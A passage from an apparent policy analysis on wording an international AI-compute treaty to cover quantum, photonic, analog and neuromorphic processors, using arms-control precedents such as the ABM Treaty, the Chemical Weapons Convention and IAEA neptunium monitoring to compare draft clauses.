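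Companies would probably resist inspection, because their pulse shapes and calibration data are valuable trade secrets. Governments would have the same concern about machines they use for code-breaking. Even for AI chips, the experts the Board consulted disagreed widely about how hard it would be to build verification into the hardware. The most optimistic estimated it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Large fault-tolerant quantum computers don't exist yet, so their makers could include tamper-resistant logging from the start, whereas inspectors of AI chips have to deal with millions already in use.

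## How could a treaty be worded to cover other kinds of processor?

A treaty could define AI hardware by what it does, set a separate limit for quantum computers, make owners report them, or let a technical body add them later. None of these is enough by itself, so a combination would be safest. In agreements on missile defence, chemical weapons and nuclear materials, governments have already had to write rules for technology their definitions left out.

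### Missile defences "based on other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles to 100 interceptors at each of two sites. It defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.

The negotiators knew that lasers or particle beams might one day do the same job, so they addressed this in Agreed Statement D. Under it, if either country created systems "based on other physical principles" that could substitute for the existing components, "specific limitations on such systems and their components would be subject to discussion" and then agreement (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972).

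The statement did not say whether a country could develop and test such a system before the two sides had agreed on limits. Article V of the treaty banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A summary of the treaty on the website of Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace organisation, says this ban was meant to reduce "the pressures of technological change". Until 1985, US officials told Congress and allies that Article V also applied to new technologies.

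On October 6, 1985, President Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles and banned only their deployment. This "broad" reading would have given Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative more freedom in its research on space-based defences.

Supporters of the broad reading argued that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty's articles already covered future technology. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* adds that the text clearly treats advanced technologies differently from traditional ones. Supporters of the narrow reading replied that the word "currently" made the listed components examples, so Article V covered any ABM system, whatever physics it relied on.

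In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memo to McFarlane the day after the broadcast, Paul Nitze called the legal question ambiguous. Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, recalled that the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and the Soviet Union had resisted them. By 1985 it was the United States that wanted more freedom. He also warned that the broad reading could backfire, because the US complaint about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk depended on reading the treaty as a whole, while the Soviet defence relied on a single sentence.

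Five days after the broadcast, Reagan declared the broad reading fully justified but kept his programme within the narrow one as a matter of policy (FAS chronology). The legal argument continued. A study by the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, supported the broad reading (Los Angeles Times, *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*). Senator Sam Nunn defended the narrow one, citing the record of the treaty's ratification. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in July 1993 (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), and the United States left the treaty in 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions*).

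In 1997, the two countries wrote a clearer rule for defences against shorter-range missiles. In a joint statement in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), they said they would not "develop, test, or deploy" space-based interceptors or substitutes based on other physical principles. An AI treaty that provides for talks about new processors should be just as specific about what developers may do before the talks end.

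### Chemicals that nobody has listed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a broad ban and three narrower lists, called schedules. The ban treats any toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the type and quantity fit the purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The schedules name the chemicals that countries must declare and let inspectors check.

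Chlorine is not on any of the lists because industry uses so much of it, but using it as a weapon is illegal. The convention's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped it on towns.

The nerve agents known as Novichoks were also not on the lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attack still broke the convention, because the general ban applied to Novichoks even before they were listed. In November 2019 the parties agreed to list them, and the change took effect in June 2020.

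A ban based on purpose leaves room to argue about which purposes are legitimate. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, killing more than 100 hostages. The parties did not decide until 2021, by a vote, that law enforcement does not justify spraying such chemicals as aerosols. An AI treaty that exempted "scientific" quantum computing could lead to similar disputes, for example if a company trained a chemistry model and then made it more general.

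### Neptunium and americium

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, defines "special fissionable material" as certain kinds of plutonium and uranium. The definition leaves out neptunium and americium, which form in nuclear reactors and can also sustain an explosive chain reaction.

The IAEA's governing board can add materials to the definition, but under the standard inspection agreements, an addition binds a country only once that country accepts it. In September 1999 the board chose a lighter arrangement. The agency exchanged letters with the countries concerned, which agreed to report their exports and stocks of separated neptunium. Inspectors could also check that operators at some plants were not separating it. The board considered americium a smaller risk, so the agency only collects information about it.

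The scheme is voluntary, but it gave the agency a way to notice a growing stockpile without full inspections. Three years later, an experiment at Los Alamos indicated that a bare sphere of about 60 kilograms of neptunium would sustain a chain reaction, which is not much more than the amount of highly enriched uranium needed. A small risk can therefore justify light monitoring, as long as the rules can become stricter if the evidence changes.

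### Four possible clauses

The simplest approach is to define the hardware by its function. With illustrative numbers, the clause could read:

> "Training hardware" means any device, or group of devices used together, that anyone uses or intends to use to set an AI's parameters, whatever physical principle the hardware works on. Each Party declares all training hardware that can complete the reference task in the Annex at least as fast as 16 H100-equivalents.

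Without the second sentence, owners would have to declare every laptop that had ever trained a small model. The reference task might be training a specified small network to a specified accuracy. Timing that task avoids converting quantum gates into FLOP, but an owner could deliberately run the task slowly. A single task would also understate the speed of a machine that was fast only on a different kind of training.

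A separate quantum threshold would be easier to apply:

> Each Party declares every quantum computer, or group of quantum computers under common control, that can perform 1,000 T gates a second on at least 100 logical qubits. A logical qubit counts only if it fails in no more than one operation in a million, measured with no runs discarded.

The earlier training example needs at least 130 logical qubits, so a threshold of 100 leaves some margin. At 1,000 T gates a second, one run of its improved solver would take about 69 days. The rule on discarded runs excludes machines that only detect errors, such as the one IBM used in its July 2026 experiment. The words "under common control" stop an owner from avoiding the threshold by dividing a large project among many small machines. No current machine comes close to the threshold, but IBM's planned Starling would probably exceed it. The numbers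 would need regular updates, because a better algorithm might run on a smaller machine.

A lighter clause would require reports and set a trigger for stronger rules:

> Every year, each Party reports the location, owner and capacity of each quantum computer with at least 50 logical qubits. If credible evidence shows that any device outside Article II can train an AI faster than 16 H100-equivalents, the Executive Council meets within 14 days. Until it decides, no Party permits the use of such devices for training.

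The first sentence resembles the neptunium scheme. The last fills the gap in Agreed Statement D by specifying what the parties may do while discussions continue.

The parties could also leave the decision to experts:

> The Coalition Technical Body may add any type of device to the definition of AI chips if it finds that the device can contribute substantially to training. The Director-General may make an urgent addition, which lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

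### How the draft agreement handles urgent changes

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, already has a procedure like this, but it doesn't cover the definition of AI chips. A Coalition Technical Body would handle day-to-day administration, headed by a Director-General whom the Executive Council appoints for four years. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto approval.

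If someone discovered a practical method of quantum training, two of these powers would be of little use. Reducing the permitted cluster size would not affect a machine whose capacity can't be meaningfully measured in H100-equivalents. Lowering the reporting threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP might cover the classical part of a hybrid run. But at the training speed Scher and colleagues estimate, 16 H100s can perform 10²¹ FLOP in about 18 hours, so the change would also cover many small, ordinary training runs.

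The power over research would help more, because the Director-General could immediately ban work on the algorithm, but a ban would come too late if the paper was already online.

Changing the definition of AI chips would be slower. The technical body can propose new technical definitions, which either council member can veto, but "fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article need a formal amendment. It isn't clear which process would apply to extending rules written for chips to ion traps. Under either process, the United States and China could make the change in a day if they agreed, since amendments need only the council's consensus, but a disagreement could block it indefinitely. All parties meet to review the agreement every three years, which is far too slow for an emergency.

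The related treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same thirty-day rule but a different council, whose 15 members decide by a majority of those present and voting if they cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. The difference would matter most if an American or Chinese laboratory made the discovery. That laboratory's government might want to keep the advantage, and under MIRI's draft it could block the new rule alone. But neither country is likely to join an agreement that lets the others outvote it on a matter of national security.

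Adding the Article II definitions to the list of urgent changes would fix most of the problem. Speed matters because, with the cubic speedup considered earlier, a quantum computer could complete a run equivalent to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 21 days, whereas the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months to agree to list the Novichoks.

### Three test cases

The next table applies the four clauses to a quantum computer that does only chemistry, a training run that combines classical and quantum processors, and the sudden discovery of a fast training algorithm.

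| Clause | Chemistry-only computer | Hybrid training run | Sudden discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition by function | Outside | Both parts inside, if fast enough together | Inside from the first planned use, but the machine may be on no register |
| Quantum threshold | Inside if large enough | Only the quantum part inside, if large enough | Inside only if the algorithm needs a machine that large |
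| Reports and a trigger | Annual report only | Quantum part halted once evidence of its speed appears | Training halted once evidence appears |
| Delegation | Outside unless the technical body adds it | Depends on what the body has added | Inside within days, if the body knows about it |

A quantum computer used for chemistry is hard to classify because nothing in its hardware prevents it from training an AI. Both tasks use the same gates and differ only in the program the owner chooses to run. A treaty that defines processors by function would exempt the machine, but inspectors would then have no record of it. A threshold for quantum processors would put it on a register, but would also subject a laboratory that has done nothing wrong to inspection.

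Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals must generally be declared and may be inspected, even though its products are legal. A treaty on processors could likewise require the operator of a large computer used for chemistry to file an annual declaration, keep the machine's control records and accept an occasional random visit.

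In the hybrid run, a declared cluster might send its gradients to a quantum processor in another country. The draft agreement treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or are "networked to perform workloads together". But a courier could carry the gradients on a portable drive, since one set for a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per number. A clause that covers devices "used together" avoids any dispute over whether devices that exchange data this way are "networked".

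The hardest case is a company that discovers an algorithm, tells nobody and runs it on a machine it already owns. Under the definition by function, the undeclared machine would break the treaty immediately, but inspectors could act only if they knew it existed. A trigger based on evidence would not take effect until an employee or an intelligence agency revealed the secret, and the technical body could not respond until then either.

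The most complete treaty would therefore legally define the processors it covers by their function, require annual reports to locate the machines, and include a power to extend inspections urgently. The quantum threshold would be most useful in the reporting rule, because a badly chosen number would do less harm there than in a ban.

### The case for covering quantum processors now

Rules are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit from breaking them. Neither the United States nor China has a quantum computer that can usefully train an AI, so neither would give up anything today by accepting limits on them. Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for prohibiting a dangerous technology in advance. The ABM Treaty supports the argument less well. The Soviet Union resisted strict limits on futuristic missile defences in 1972, before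 either country had them, and the United States reinterpreted the limits once it had a programme they might restrict.

A gap in a treaty can also attract investment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each country's total tonnage of battleships. It limited the size and guns of each cruiser, but not how many cruisers a country could have. The naval powers then competed in building cruisers up to those limits, until another treaty restricted cruiser building in 1930.

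An AI treaty would create a similar incentive. Without a treaty, a quantum computer has to be better value than thousands of additional GPUs, but a developer who wanted to avoid a treaty's inspectors would compare it with only the 16 H100s that an owner could leave undeclared.

In the earlier trillion-parameter example, 16 H100s would need nearly eight hours, while the improved quantum method would need about 1,800 years at realistic gate speeds. Against 16 H100s instead of 2,500, the crossover point falls from about 5 × 10²⁰ parameters to about 3 × 10¹⁸, which is still three million times the size of the example. A treaty would make research on quantum training more attractive, but the known method would still be unusable.

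Covering quantum processors early could also impose very little burden. No current machine has 50 reliable logical qubits, so if the reporting threshold were set there, no one would have to file a report at first. Manufacturers would know the rule before they designed larger computers.

### The case against

The main objection to covering quantum processors is that they may never speed up AI training, since nobody has found the algorithm this would need. Negotiators have limited time and goodwill, and the largest known risks come from classical chips. A dispute over quantum processors could delay or prevent an agreement on the hardware that developers use.

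The burden on chemistry and materials research would also grow as more machines crossed the thresholds. Even a simple register would give a rival country a list of important laboratories. Kop warns that rules based on incomplete knowledge of quantum technology could stifle innovation or lock the industry into inferior designs. For example, a threshold that counted only certain kinds of qubit might encourage companies to choose a design for legal reasons. Kop also proposes an international agency, so his warning is more about badly timed or badly designed rules than about regulation in general.

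Broad definitions are also hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins according to their purpose, much as the chemical convention bans poisons, but it has no inspectorate and no lists of declared materials. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. A clause covering any device "whatever its physical principle" would be similarly weak if inspectors had no way to find the devices.

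These objections are strong against immediate inspections or limits on building quantum computers, but much weaker against a definition that covers quantum training, a reporting threshold above the size of today's machines, and a procedure for urgent changes. These three measures would impose little burden if quantum training never worked, and would save months of negotiation if it did. The parties should still be willing to drop the reporting threshold if it endangered the rest of the agreement, because they could add it later, when machines approached that size.

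### Are analog, photonic and neuromorphic chips the nearer gap?

Other unconventional chips are probably a more immediate gap in treaty coverage than quantum processors, because they already run AI models. Photonic chips calculate with light. Analog chips use continuous quantities, such as electrical currents, instead of bits. Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of nerve cells that send brief pulses.

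In April 2025 the US company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its photonic processor could run standard image-recognition and language networks with nearly the accuracy of an electronic chip. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 7% of an H100's peak speed, on about 80 watts. By these figures, it performed fewer operations per watt than an H100 does at its peak.

Microsoft researchers described an analog optical computer in *Nature* that September. They projected that a mature version could be more than 100 times as energy-efficient as leading GPUs, but the prototype handled only 256 weights at once, or 4,096 when the work was divided up. Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chip has come closer to running ordinary language models. In 2025 researchers used it to run a model with 370 million parameters, at up to three times the speed of conventional models on a small GPU.

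These demonstrations all ran networks that were already trained. An experiment from 2024 is more relevant to a training treaty. A team that included the French company LightOn trained transformers with more than a billion parameters, using an optical device for one step of the calculation and conventional chips for the rest. A billion parameters is small for a language model, and the method replaced backpropagation with a cruder way of sending errors back through the network. It is still a far larger demonstration of training than any on a quantum processor.

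In October 2025 researchers at Peking University used analog memory chips to solve systems of linear equations, the kind of problem the quantum algorithm HHL is designed for. They reached 24-bit precision and projected a thousand times the throughput of digital processors, although their experiment used only 16-by-16 matrices.

Many of these devices would already count as AI chips under the draft agreement, which covers integrated circuits designed for AI and made with a process of 28 nanometres or better. Loihi 2, for example, is made with an advanced process. But photonic circuits often don't need one, because the channels that carry the light are typically hundreds of nanometres wide. The digital chips that control a photonic processor might bring it under the rules, but a manufacturer could use chips made with an older process.

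Older processes would also make production harder to monitor, because far more factories can make chips with them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The draft's measure of capacity works better for these chips than for quantum processors, because these chips do much the same arithmetic as a GPU. Lightmatter's processor would count as about 0.07 of an H100, so an owner could keep about 240 of them undeclared. Analog chips are harder to score, because the formula multiplies speed by the number of bits and a continuous current has no fixed number of bits. The Peking University chips stored only 3 bits in each memory cell but produced 24-bit answers by repeating and refining the calculation. Using 3 bits instead of 24 would cut their score to one-eighth.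 Neuromorphic chips are hard to score for a different reason. Their pulses are either present or absent, so the chip can often add a weight without multiplying anything.

Small changes to the draft would fix most of these problems. The parties could drop the 28-nanometre condition for chips designed for AI, count additions as well as multiplications, and measure the precision of an analog chip's answers instead of accepting the maker's figure. Article VIII already restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so if the definition included these devices, the technical body could also monitor or ban work on better ones.
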